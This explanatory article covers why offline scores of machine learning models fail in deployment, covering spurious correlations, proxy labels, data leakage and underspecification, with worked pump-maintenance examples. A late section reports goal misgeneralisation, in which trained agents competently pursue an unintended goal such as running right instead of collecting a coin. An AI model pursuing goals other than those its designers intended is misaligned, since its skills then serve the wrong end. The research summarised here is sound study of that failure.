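# Why offline metrics fail to predict how machine learning models perform in deployment: spurious correlations and proxy objectives

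## What an offline score measures and what deployment requires

A machine learning model is a program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs is fitted to recorded examples. Engineers usually choose among candidate models by an offline metric, a score computed on stored data before anyone uses the model. The people who pay for the model, however, want outcomes such as fewer breakdowns, fewer deaths or lower bills. Deployed value is how much using the model changes those outcomes.

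A model with a high offline score often fails to be useful in deployment, and two causes are common. The model may rely on a spurious correlation, an association between an input and the label that holds in the collected data but not in deployment. Or the engineers may have trained and scored it on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, review prediction systems in courts, hospitals, schools and social services, and conclude that some of them fail to improve anyone's outcomes even though the models were accurate on their training data.

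### A plant with forty pumps

Predictive maintenance means servicing equipment when a model forecasts a failure, instead of on a fixed schedule or after a breakdown. The goal is to reduce unplanned downtime while spending less, which is easy to state and makes this a convenient example.

In *Short-Horizon Predictive Maintenance of Industrial Pumps Using Time-Series Features and Machine Learning*, Alghtus, Gannan and colleagues (2025) studied a centrifugal pump in Qatar. Its logger recorded five signals every minute: vibration, temperature, flow, pressure and electrical current. They cut the record into windows of 60 or 120 minutes and summarised each signal in each window by its mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and slope. These 25 numbers are the model's input.

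Each window also needs a label, the answer the model should have given. The obvious source is the maintenance record, which is usually messy. *Plant Memory* (2026) describes a month of work orders from a rice-processing unit. One elevator had three separate orders that were not linked as one recurring problem. Some bearing replacements were tagged "preventive" while comparable jobs were tagged "corrective", and the root cause and downtime were mostly missing. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) reports similar problems in an archive of 16,316 records, where the action field may hold only a broad verb such as "repair".

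Engineers can also label data by applying a rule or by listening to the machine. *Spiking Neural Networks for Low-Power Vibration-Based Predictive Maintenance* (2025) describes a pump test rig on which any suction pressure below 0.75 bar counted as cavitation (vapour bubbles forming and collapsing in the liquid). An experienced operator then adjusted the labels by listening with a stethoscope. Alghtus and colleagues used two limits for each sensor. A reading above the engineering limit is a critical alert, and a reading below that limit but above the 95th percentile of the sensor's past values is an early warning. For vibration, the engineering limit is 5.00 mm/s and the 95th percentile is 1.65 mm/s.

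The model's output takes one of three common forms. It may be a fault class, such as a worn bearing, so the crew knows which parts to bring. It may be the probability that the pump will fail within some period, and the planner books a repair when that probability passes a cutoff. The period has to leave time for booking. Spiegel, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning for Predictive Maintenance*, gave their model ten weeks of observations, left one week free for scheduling, and predicted whether the device would fail in the week after that. Or the output may be the remaining useful life, the time left before the component fails, which the planner uses to decide whether the pump can wait until the next service date.

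### What the score measures

Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, set out the standard theory in the course of a study of bearing faults. Inputs $x$ and labels $y$ come from some unknown probability distribution $P$. A loss function $L$ puts a number on each wrong answer. The quantity that the engineer would like to make small is the true risk, the expected loss over everything $P$ can produce:

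$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[L(f(x), y)]$$

Nobody knows $P$, so training minimises the empirical risk instead, which is the average loss over the $N$ examples at hand:

$$R_{emp}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f(x_i), y_i)$$

A model's loss on its training examples makes it look better than it is, because its parameters were chosen to fit those examples. Engineers therefore divide the data into three parts. They fit the parameters on the training set and use the validation set to choose settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of trees in a random forest (a model that takes a vote among many decision trees). They keep the test set for one final measurement. If the test cases are independent draws from $P$, and nothing about them influenced the earlier choices, the average test loss is an unbiased estimate of the true risk.

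That guarantee covers only $P$. To apply the estimate to next month's pumps, the engineer has to assume that next month's cases also come from $P$. Spiegel and colleagues make this assumption explicit. They hypothesize that the signs that precede a failure are similar in the training and test periods because both come from the same distribution.

Most reports of pump models give a few simpler scores, which can be defined using one table. The table shows the results of Alghtus and colleagues for a random forest that used 60 minutes of data to forecast the pump's state five minutes later.

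| | Model warned | Model did not warn |
|---|---|---|
| Warning state followed (39 windows) | 27 | 12 |
| Pump stayed normal (119 windows) | 18 | 101 |

Accuracy is the share of all windows that the model classified correctly, (27 + 101) / 158, or 81%. Recall is the share of real warning states that it caught, 27 / 39, or 69%. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal windows on which it warned, 18 / 119, or 15%. A model that never warned would have a recall of zero but an accuracy of 119 / 158, or 75%, only six percentage points below the random forest's.

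The problem gets worse as faults get rarer. A companion paper, *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps* (Alghtus, Gannan and colleagues, 2025), reports a support vector machine (a classifier that draws a boundary between classes) with 97–99% accuracy on each of the five signals. But its recall on early warnings ranged from 0 on the flow signal to 0.67.

All of these figures depend on a cutoff. The random forest gives each window a score, and someone chooses how high it must be to trigger an alarm. A higher cutoff gives fewer false alarms but lower recall. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible cutoff, doesn't require choosing one. It equals the probability that the model scores a random faulty window above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on how common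 faults are, but it averages over cutoffs that no plant would use.

### What the plant gets

To write down deployed value one needs the crew's actions as well as the model's outputs. Liu and colleagues use a notation from causal inference. $X$ is what the plant knows about a pump, $d$ is a decision such as "replace the seal" or "leave it", and $Y(d)$ is the outcome that would follow from that decision. A policy $\pi$ turns information into a decision. The commonest policy is a threshold: act if the predicted risk is above $t$. Add a payoff $u(d, y)$, in money or in hours of downtime avoided, and the value of a policy is the expected payoff of the actions it leads to:

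$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,u(\pi(X),\, Y(\pi(X)))\,]$$

The model's deployed value is $V$ under the policy that uses it, minus $V$ under the crew's current practice. If an experienced fitter already hears most bad bearings, a model can add little, however well it scores offline.

The offline score, by contrast, is an average, $\frac{1}{n}\sum m(f(x_i), y_i)$, where $m$ compares a prediction with a recorded label. It includes no action or payoff, and each $y_i$ is an outcome that resulted from the plant's previous practices.

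Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, in *Prediction Policy Problems*, separate the two ways in which a decision can pay. In the notation above, the effect of changing a decision $d$ on the payoff is

$$\frac{du}{dd} = \frac{\partial u}{\partial d}(Y) + \frac{\partial u}{\partial Y}\frac{\partial Y}{\partial d}$$

Their example for the first term is an umbrella. It has no effect on the rain and is useful only if it rains, so a good forecast is enough to decide whether to take one. Their example for the second term is a rain dance, which is worth doing only if it causes rain. Ordering a spare seal for a pump is like taking an umbrella, because the decision depends on how likely the current seal is to fail. Changing the lubricant is like the rain dance, because even an accurate forecast of failure cannot show whether the new lubricant helps. Most maintenance decisions depend on both a forecast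 and the effect of the work.

Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues (2023), in *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance*, turn this into a number for remaining-life forecasts. They run a forecast through a fixed replacement policy and compute the long-run cost per unit of time, which is the expected maintenance cost of one component life divided by the expected length of that life. Then they compare it with the cost under perfect foresight:

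$$M = \frac{\text{cost rate with the model} - \text{cost rate with perfect foresight}}{\text{cost rate with perfect foresight}}$$

Suppose a planned replacement costs 1 unit and a breakdown costs 10. Following the model, the crew replaces one pump on day 90 and another on day 110, and a third breaks down on day 100. That is 12 units over 300 days, or 0.040 a day. Had the crew known that the pumps would fail on days 120, 130 and 100, it would have replaced each one just before it failed, for 3 units over about 350 days, or 0.0086 a day. $M$ is about 3.7, mostly because of the single breakdown, and an average forecast error in days would not show this.

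Kamariotis and colleagues can compute $M$ from stored data because their simulated engines all run until they fail, and because they assume that a replacement makes the component as good as new. A working plant does not let forty pumps run until they fail just to collect data.

### Five conditions

An offline score predicts deployed value when five conditions hold:

1. The test data are independent of the training data.
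2. Deployment resembles the test.
3. The metric and the labels track the goal.
4. Acting on predictions does not change the outcomes in ways the records miss.
5. The live system runs the same model on the same inputs.

A score can still turn out right when one of them fails, but then only by luck or because the failure is small.

Independence is easy to lose with sensor data. Alghtus and colleagues slide their window forward one minute at a time, so two neighbouring 60-minute windows share 59 minutes. If an engineer splits these windows at random into training and test sets, nearly every test window has a near-copy in the training set, and a model can score well by memorizing the copy. This is a form of data leakage, in which the training and test data share information that the model will not have in use. Splitting by date removes most of the copies, but the test still covers only pumps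 that are also in the training set, so it does not measure how well the model would work on a pump the plant adds later.

Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, assume that every maintenance model will eventually be used on a new machine. They had an AI coding agent reimplement three published methods for diagnosing bearing faults and held out one whole bearing per class for testing. Methods with published accuracies of 99.7–99.9% reached 58–67% on this test. Chen and colleagues could not obtain the original data splits, so they cannot rule out that the published figures used different ones. Flaws in the reimplementations might also explain some of the drop.

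Even an independent test can differ from the conditions in deployment. In the Qatari record, temperature warnings cluster in the warmer periods, so if an engineer trains and tests a model on data from January to March, that data includes little that resembles August. This difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later applied to is called distribution shift. Even a change in how common faults are can make alarms much less reliable. In the table above, a quarter of the windows led to a warning state. Suppose the recall and false-alarm rate stay the same for a pump where only one window in a hundred does. Out of 10,000 windows, the model catches 69 of the 100 real cases and raises about 1,500 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 23 is real. The AUROC is unchanged, but the crew would probably stop responding to the alarms. A similar problem has occurred in hospitals.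 Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients.

The pump labels fail the third condition. By construction, about 5% of a sensor's readings lie above their own 95th percentile, whatever the pump's condition. Five sensors that cross their limits at different times would therefore put the pump in the warning state about 25% of the time, which matches the 39 warning windows out of 158. In the companion study, no real reading crossed an engineering limit. A random forest in that study reached 100% accuracy by predicting each label from the same reading that had determined it. The model had only relearned the thresholds, so its accuracy is not evidence that it can predict pump failure.

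Remaining-life forecasts have a subtler version of the problem. Research papers on a standard set of simulated engines usually cap the true remaining life at 125 cycles before computing the error. With the cap, three of the four published methods that Chen and colleagues reimplemented erred by 13.7 to 18.7 cycles. When the agent rebuilt the four methods to predict the uncapped life, they erred by 31 to 37 cycles on the same engines. The errors were still 25 to 34 cycles among engines within 125 cycles of failure, where the cap changes nothing, so engines with longer remaining lives do not account for all of the difference. The choice of metric can also break this condition, because accuracy gives a missed failure and a needless inspection the same weight, and a plant almost never does.

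The fourth condition concerns how the crew responds to an alarm. If the model flags pump 12, the crew changes a bearing, and the pump keeps running, the log looks the same as it would after a false alarm. A worse case is when management stops servicing pumps with a poor forecast because they seem not worth the money. If servicing would have helped, those pumps now fail sooner, which makes the forecasts look more accurate.

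van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that this can happen, using a hypothetical cancer clinic as their example. The clinic reserves radiotherapy for the patients whom its model expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the policy withholds treatment from the people it would have helped. They die sooner, the gap between the two groups widens, and the model still separates them well after deployment. The same paper contains an odder result. If a model's predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies both before and after the clinic starts acting on it, the model was useless for decisions, because acting on it changed nothing.

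One response is to estimate the effect of maintenance. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) uses data from more than 4,000 maintenance contracts to predict how many failures and overhauls a machine would have at each frequency of preventive maintenance.

The last condition can fail because of ordinary engineering details. An engineer cleaning stored data can fill a gap in the pressure signal using the readings before and after it, but on a live pump the later reading does not exist yet. A technician may replace a vibration sensor with one that uses different units. Engineers also often convert the model to another format for deployment. *Seamless Deployment of Machine Learning Inference at the Far Edge* (2026) describes a random forest, trained on simulated engines, that engineers export as a 6.1 MB file to run on a small computer beside the machine. Someone has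 to check that the exported file gives the same answers as the original. Careful researchers make similar mistakes. On one dataset, Chen and colleagues' evaluation program at first left out an input file that the task specification included, and they had to rerun every delivered predictor.

### A wrong correlation and a wrong objective

Suppose ten of the forty pumps stand on an old concrete base that rattles, and by chance most of last year's failures happened there. A model may learn this spurious correlation and predict failure from the rattle. Its labels are correct and its metric is sensible, but the rule stops working once the plant rebuilds the base.

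Suppose instead that a model forecasts threshold crossings correctly on every pump and in every season, so the association it learned holds everywhere. Bearings still seize without warning because the model was trained on the wrong objective, with labels that never recorded a seizure.

The two problems need different tests. Testing on pumps with a different base will reveal that a model relies on the rattle, because its accuracy will fall. The threshold model will still score highly on any pump, so the engineer has to count breakdowns to find its flaw.

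Spurious correlations and poor metrics can affect the same evaluation. In the bearing studies that Vieira and colleagues examined, a model could identify the fault in a recording by recognising a physical bearing it had memorised. The researchers also scored models by accuracy, which Vieira and colleagues call a "poor proxy" for real-world performance. Fixing one problem would not fix the other, so Vieira and colleagues changed both the way the data was split and the metric.

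In the pump plant, the two faults can hide each other. Suppose an engineer counts every work order tagged "corrective" as a failure, and one night-shift clerk puts that tag on nearly every order. The model learns to predict failure for orders opened at night, and it scores well. When the clerk retires, the score drops. The engineer thinks the model has stopped predicting failures and looks for a change in the pumps rather than in the tagging.

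## How training leads a model to rely on a spurious correlation

Training minimises the average loss on the collected data, so the model can learn to use any input that reduces this loss, even if that input will not be informative in the next plant.

### Core and spurious features

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, give a common formal definition. Split the input into two parts, $x = (x^c, x^s)$, and write $P_{train}$ for the distribution of the collected data and $P_{dep}$ for the distribution in deployment. Then $x^c$ is a core feature and $x^s$ a spurious feature if

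$$P_{train}(x^c \mid y) = P_{dep}(x^c \mid y), \qquad P_{train}(x^s \mid y) \neq P_{dep}(x^s \mid y).$$

For the pumps, the first equation means that failing pumps vibrate the same way in both places, and that healthy pumps also vibrate the same way in both. The second means that the share of failing pumps on a rattling base differs between the two places.

Whether a feature is spurious under this definition depends on where the model will be used. If the plant never rebuilds the base and failures keep clustering there, the rattle remains a good predictor. The training data alone can't show whether a feature is spurious, because they don't determine $P_{dep}$. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) start from a set of possible deployment distributions and take the classifier with the smallest worst-case error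 over that set. The features it uses are the core features (they call them invariant), and the rest are spurious. Someone therefore has to decide which changes are possible before identifying the spurious features.

### Two cues for one fault

Suppose half of the recorded cases are faulty pumps ($y = +1$) and half are healthy pumps ($y = -1$). The model has two inputs, each either $+1$ or $-1$. The vibration cue $v$ agrees with the label 80% of the time in every plant. The load cue $l$ is $+1$ if the pump was running at heavy load and $-1$ if it was running at light load. It agrees with the label 95% of the time in the collected data, because the plant happened to run most of its worn pumps at heavy load that year. Given the label, the two cues are independent.

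Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of a fault:

$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1\mid v,l)}{P(y=-1\mid v,l)} = v\,\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} + l\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 1.39\,v + 2.94\,l$$

The two terms add because the cues are independent given the label, and there is no constant because the classes are balanced. Since 2.94 is larger than 1.39, the sum always has the sign of $l$, so the most accurate rule on these data always follows the load cue. Vibration changes only the estimated probability of a fault. If both cues point to a fault, that probability is 98.7%. If load points to a fault and vibration doesn't, it is still 82.6%.

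The model is then deployed at a plant that assigns pumps to heavy or light load at random, so the load cue agrees with the label 50% of the time.

| Rule | Accuracy on the collected data | Accuracy in the new plant |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the load cue | 95% | 50% |
| Follow the vibration cue | 80% | 80% |

An engineer who compares the two rules on held-out records from the first plant will choose the load rule, which scores 15 percentage points higher there but does no better than chance in the second plant. A larger test set from the same records would only make the engineer more confident in the wrong choice. The probabilities are also wrong in the second plant, where a prediction made with 98.7% confidence is right 80% of the time and one made with 82.6% confidence is right 20%.

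The load rule is more accurate than the vibration rule wherever the load cue agrees with the label more than 80% of the time. It would therefore still be the better choice if the correlation were somewhat weaker, but records from one plant can't show how much weaker it will be elsewhere.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of case a structural failure, because a model that ignores the spurious feature cannot reach the best score on the training distribution. Its medical example is a network that relied on surgical ink to diagnose skin lesions. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink carried information that might not have been visible in the lesion itself. In deployment, the network would help make that judgement, before any ink had been drawn.

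The two-cue result depends on vibration being an imperfect cue. If vibration agreed with the label 99% of the time, its weight would be $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ and the best rule would follow it. But models also take shortcuts when the core feature determines the label completely, so better sensors alone may not solve the problem.

### Geometry

Nagarajan and colleagues study this case by making the task as easy as they can. The core feature fully predicts the label, and a straight line separates the classes. The spurious feature takes two values and is independent of the core feature given the label. In their simplest dataset, the core feature equals the label, so only four points are possible.

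A linear classifier on the pump data predicts a fault when $w_v v + w_l l$ is positive. Many choices of weights separate the classes perfectly. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights, measured by $\sqrt{w_v^2 + w_l^2}$, that satisfy $y(w_v v + w_l l) \geq 1$ on every training example. Gradient descent, the standard training method, eventually approaches this classifier when a linear classifier can separate the data. On the four points, the conditions are $w_v + w_l \geq 1$ for pumps whose load cue agrees with the label and $w_v - w_l \geq 1$ for the exceptions. The smallest solution is $w_v = 1$, $w_l = 0$, so the max-margin classifier ignores load, however strongly load correlates with the label.

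Real data differ from the four points in their geometry. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to growing samples of handwritten digits and small photographs, and found that larger samples required larger weights. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more of the rare, hard cases, which lie close to the boundary. The minority group, where the spurious feature disagrees with the label, has fewer examples than the majority group, where it agrees, so the minority takes smaller weights to fit.

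Let vibration now be a continuous reading, with the true boundary at zero. Among the many pumps whose load cue agrees with the label, the most borderline has a reading 0.2 from the boundary. Among the few exceptions, none is closer than 1. A classifier that uses vibration alone needs $0.2\,w_v \geq 1$, so $w_v = 5$. A classifier that also uses load has to satisfy

$$0.2\,w_v + w_l \geq 1, \qquad w_v - w_l \geq 1,$$

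and the smallest solution is $w_v \approx 1.67$, $w_l \approx 0.67$. Its overall size is 1.8 instead of 5, so this is the max-margin classifier. It gets every training example right. In a new plant, though, it misclassifies any pump whose load cue is wrong and whose vibration reading is within 0.4 of the boundary. The vibration-only classifier would make none of these errors.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference between the groups a geometric skew. Let $\lVert w_{min} \rVert$ be the size of the smallest core-only weights that fit the minority, and $\lVert w_{all} \rVert$ the size of those that fit everyone. With the spurious feature scaled to $\pm 1$, they prove in simplified form that

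$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w_{min}\rVert}{\lVert w_{all}\rVert}} \;\leq\; w_{sp} \;\leq\; \frac{\lVert w_{all}\rVert}{\lVert w_{min}\rVert} - 1,$$

where $w_{sp}$ is the weight on the spurious feature. When the exceptions are very few, the ratio under the root approaches zero and the spurious weight is at least about 1, enough to flip predictions when the correlation reverses. When the two groups are equally hard to fit, the upper bound goes to zero.

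The theorem covers linear classifiers, but the same paper reports similar failures in ResNets, a common family of image networks. In one experiment, the researchers added a coloured line to each photograph. The line's colour correlated with the class in training, and accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points when they changed that correlation at test time. In another experiment, most photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and the rest had a green one, with no correlation between tint and animal. Accuracy still fell by at least 20 points when every test photograph had the green tint. The researchers attribute this drop to a correlation that a person would not see, between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels.

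### Training time

A geometric skew is a property of the data. Nagarajan and colleagues also found a statistical skew, which arises because training stops after a finite time. It affects even a model trained on the four-point dataset, where the max-margin classifier gives load no weight.

Let $p$ be the share of training examples in which load agrees with the label. Use the exponential loss, $e^{-y(w_v v + w_l l)}$, which is large when the classifier is confidently wrong and close to zero when it is confidently right. On the four points, the average loss is

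$$L = p\,e^{-(w_v + w_l)} + (1-p)\,e^{-(w_v - w_l)}.$$

Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that reduces $L$ fastest. With very small steps, the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{dw_v}{dt} = p\,e^{-(w_v+w_l)} + (1-p)\,e^{-(w_v-w_l)}, \qquad \frac{dw_l}{dt} = p\,e^{-(w_v+w_l)} - (1-p)\,e^{-(w_v-w_l)},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by their size. Both weights start at zero. At that moment the vibration weight grows at rate 1 and the load weight at rate $2p - 1$, which is 0.9 if $p = 0.95$. Gradient descent picks up nearly as much of the spurious feature as of the core feature.

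To see what happens later, add the two equations and then subtract them. This separates the variables:

$$\frac{d(w_v+w_l)}{dt} = 2p\,e^{-(w_v+w_l)}, \qquad \frac{d(w_v-w_l)}{dt} = 2(1-p)\,e^{-(w_v-w_l)}.$$

Each equation has the form $du/dt = c\,e^{-u}$. Multiplying by $e^u$ and integrating from $u = 0$ gives $u = \ln(1 + ct)$, so

$$w_v + w_l = \ln(1+2pt), \qquad w_v - w_l = \ln(1+2(1-p)t).$$

Half the difference between these two expressions is the load weight, and half their sum is the vibration weight. As $t$ grows, the load weight approaches $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and stays there. It never returns to zero. The vibration weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically. For $p = 0.95$:

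| Training time $t$ | Vibration weight | Load weight | Load weight / vibration weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.98 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

Training a thousand times longer, from 1,000 to 1,000,000, only about halves the relative weight on load. If $p$ were 0.5, the load weight would be zero throughout training.

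The vibration weight is always larger than the load weight, so the classifier gets all four points right at every stage, even if the correlation reverses. It can misclassify points when the readings also change in size. At $t = 100$, a load reading of 3 in the wrong direction outweighs a normal vibration reading of 1.

To test whether neural networks behave the same way, Nagarajan and colleagues had to remove the geometric skew. They made two copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a feature that disagreed. Then they duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so this changed the frequencies but not the geometry. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature.

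### Simplicity bias, starvation and memorisation

In the tasks above, the core feature is as simple as the spurious one, but in practice it is usually more complex. A pump's load is a single number, while a worn bearing may show up as a pattern across many frequencies. When several rules fit the data, gradient descent tends to learn a simple one, which is called simplicity bias. Nagarajan and colleagues describe earlier theoretical work that explains shortcuts in this way, usually by assuming that both features predict the label perfectly and that the spurious one is easier to learn. One of the test sets used by Barsbey and colleagues has a similar contrast. Each input contains two strings of binary digits, and the label is whether the longer string has an odd number of ones. In most training examples the shorter string gives the same answer, and a network can more easily learn to count the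 ones in it.

Learning the easy feature first is harmful mainly because it slows the learning of other features, an effect known as gradient starvation. With the logistic loss, which most classifiers use, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to $1/(1+e^{m})$, where $m$ is the margin, the score in favour of the correct answer. An untrained model has $m = 0$ everywhere, so every example has an influence of 0.5. Suppose the load cue alone then brings the 95% of examples that fit it to $m = 4$ and the other 5% to $m = -4$. The influence of each example that fits the cue falls to 0.018, and the average over all examples falls from 0.5 to 0.066. The vibration weight now grows at roughly an eighth of its original speed, although vibration is as informative as before.

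The exceptions account for about three quarters of the remaining influence. To get them right, the model has to use vibration or memorise them one by one.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can keep relying on a spurious feature because it memorizes the exceptions. The simulated inputs contain a core feature, a spurious feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and random noise unique to each example. The researchers make the spurious feature five times larger so that a model learns it faster. Without the noise, the model first learns the spurious feature and classifies the majority of examples correctly. It then shifts its weight to the core feature to fix its errors on the exceptions, and ends up classifying new cases correctly. With the noise, the model identifies each exception individually, so training loss reaches zero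 before the model has learned the core feature.

Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models, in the limit of very many examples and very weak regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The model classifies every training example correctly with or without the noise. Its predictions on new examples match the true label when there is no noise, but they match the spurious feature when there are enough noise dimensions and that feature is strong enough. The result without noise is compatible with the statistical skew, where some weight on load remained without any memorisation, because the theorem describes the end of training and the table above shows how slowly training gets there.

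Pump data contain many details that a model can memorise, because every machine has its own mounting, wear and sensor noise. A bearing's identity can therefore become a spurious feature.

The average test score may do little to reveal that a model relies on a spurious feature. In this simulation, a model that always follows the spurious feature scores 90% on new data with the same correlation. The core-feature model would score higher, so the offline metric ranks the two correctly, unlike in the two-cue example. But ordinary training never produced the core-feature model, and an engineer without a better model for comparison might be satisfied with 90%.

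Bayat and colleagues also report accuracy on two standard image datasets, measured separately for each combination of label and spurious feature. On Waterbirds, where the background correlates with the type of bird, a model trained in the ordinary way averaged 97.3% accuracy but reached only 72.6% on the worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender, the figures were 95.6% and 47.2%. Despite its high average, the CelebA model did worse than random guessing on one group of people.

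### Equal scores, different models

In the two-cue example, retraining on the same data would give the same rule. But D'Amour and colleagues describe training procedures that can return many different models with about the same score on held-out data from the training distribution. They call these procedures underspecified. Some of the models may rely on core features and others on shortcuts, and arbitrary details determine which one the engineer gets.

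One of their examples uses a standard epidemic model instead of a neural network. The model has two parameters, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, $\beta = 0.25$ with $D = 20$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both give growth of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But about 48% of the population is infectious at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 5% with the second. Fitting the early curve more carefully would not reveal which forecast is right.

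D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. The researchers then tested the copies on heavily pixelated versions of the ImageNet photographs. This was a stress test, an evaluation of a specific behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover.

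| | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated photographs | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The drop in the mean is a familiar sign of distribution shift. The spread is evidence of underspecification, because copies that scored almost the same on ordinary photographs differed about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. There was also no detectable correlation between a copy's score on ordinary photographs and its score on corrupted ones. A larger network trained on far more data was more accurate on both tests, but its copies also varied more on corrupted photographs than on ordinary ones.

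Pixelation is not itself a spurious feature, so this experiment does not show that the copies used different shortcuts. An experiment with BERT, a language model from Google, comes closer to showing this. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions to rate how similar two sentences are, and every version's ratings had a correlation with human ratings between 0.87 and 0.90. In the stress test, each version compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a man or a woman. The correlation between a version's ratings and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some versions relied on gender much more than others, but those that relied on it less were about as accurate.

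As a check, the engineer can train the pump model several times with different seeds and test every copy on a plant that contributed no training data. If all the copies fail in the same way, the training data probably favour the shortcut, and the engineer needs different data or must accept a lower offline score. If some copies do well and others badly, the same training setup can produce a good model without lowering the offline score, but the ordinary test can't show which copies are good.

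### Goal misgeneralisation

The same failure occurs in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. In unfamiliar conditions, an agent may stop functioning, or it may keep its skills but use them for something the designers did not intend. The second outcome is called goal misgeneralisation.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated reliance on a spurious correlation with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When the researchers placed the coin randomly, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Getting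 the coin and going right had earned identical rewards in training, because position was a spurious feature that correlated perfectly with the core feature, the coin.

The reward function was correct, since it gave reward for collecting coins and for nothing else. Rewriting it would not help, even though the agent behaves as if it had been trained on the wrong objective. The agent did go for the coin far more often when the researchers placed it randomly in just 2% of the training levels. A few exceptions may be enough here because the game generates its levels automatically, which makes them hard to memorise individually. In a related maze experiment, however, the researchers varied the target's position within a region in one corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

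It is debatable whether such an agent has a goal at all. "Go right" is the researchers' description of its behaviour. A tall wall also marked the end of every training level, so they had to run further tests to rule out "go to the tall wall". *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) avoids the issue by defining the failure without any claim about what the agent represents internally. Under this definition, the agent could achieve the intended goal in the new setting, perhaps after a little extra training, but its behaviour there fits some other goal.

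They also show why retained skill can lead to worse results. They studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points, although it could observe the losses. An agent acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

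### What the learning rate changes

Some ordinary training settings affect how much a model relies on shortcuts. Barsbey and colleagues studied the learning rate, which controls the size of each gradient descent step. They trained several network designs on synthetic data, altered images and real photographs, including Waterbirds and CelebA. In one dataset, Colored MNIST, the colour of a handwritten digit matches its class in 97.5% of training examples but is uninformative in the test set. Across datasets and designs, larger learning rates tended to give higher accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation. The networks also made more use of core features, and the researchers could remove more of their parameters without losing accuracy.

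Their explanation is that large steps quickly make a network confident in the shortcut, and therefore confidently wrong about the exceptions, which are the examples that contradict it. The influence formula for the logistic loss shows why that could help. If 5% of examples are exceptions, they supply 5% of the total influence at the start, about 74% when the margins reach $\pm 4$, and about 96% at $\pm 6$, so the updates come to depend almost entirely on the examples the shortcut gets wrong. The explanation is probably incomplete, because this would not help a network that went on to memorise the exceptions.

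Barsbey and colleagues also argue that large learning rates do well on standard image benchmarks partly because those benchmarks contain rare or hidden spurious correlations. If so, some engineers who use large learning rates have been reducing their models' reliance on shortcuts without knowing it. They would have trouble doing so deliberately with an ordinary validation set, because when only 2.5% of examples contradict the shortcut, a model that always follows it can score within 2.5 percentage points of a perfect one.

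Most of these datasets have a core feature that determines the label completely, so a network that uses it makes no errors on the training data. But in the two-cue plant, the vibration cue is right only 80% of the time, and the load rule has the lowest error on the collected data whatever the learning rate. Better optimisation would only make the network find the load rule more reliably.

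## Test sets that share the shortcut: data leakage in bearing fault diagnosis

A held-out test cannot expose a shortcut that also works on the test data. In the two-cue example, the load cue agreed with the label as often in the held-out records as in the training records. Bearing studies often have a worse version of this problem, because researchers divide the recordings in a way that lets a shortcut work on the test data even though it would be useless on any other bearing.

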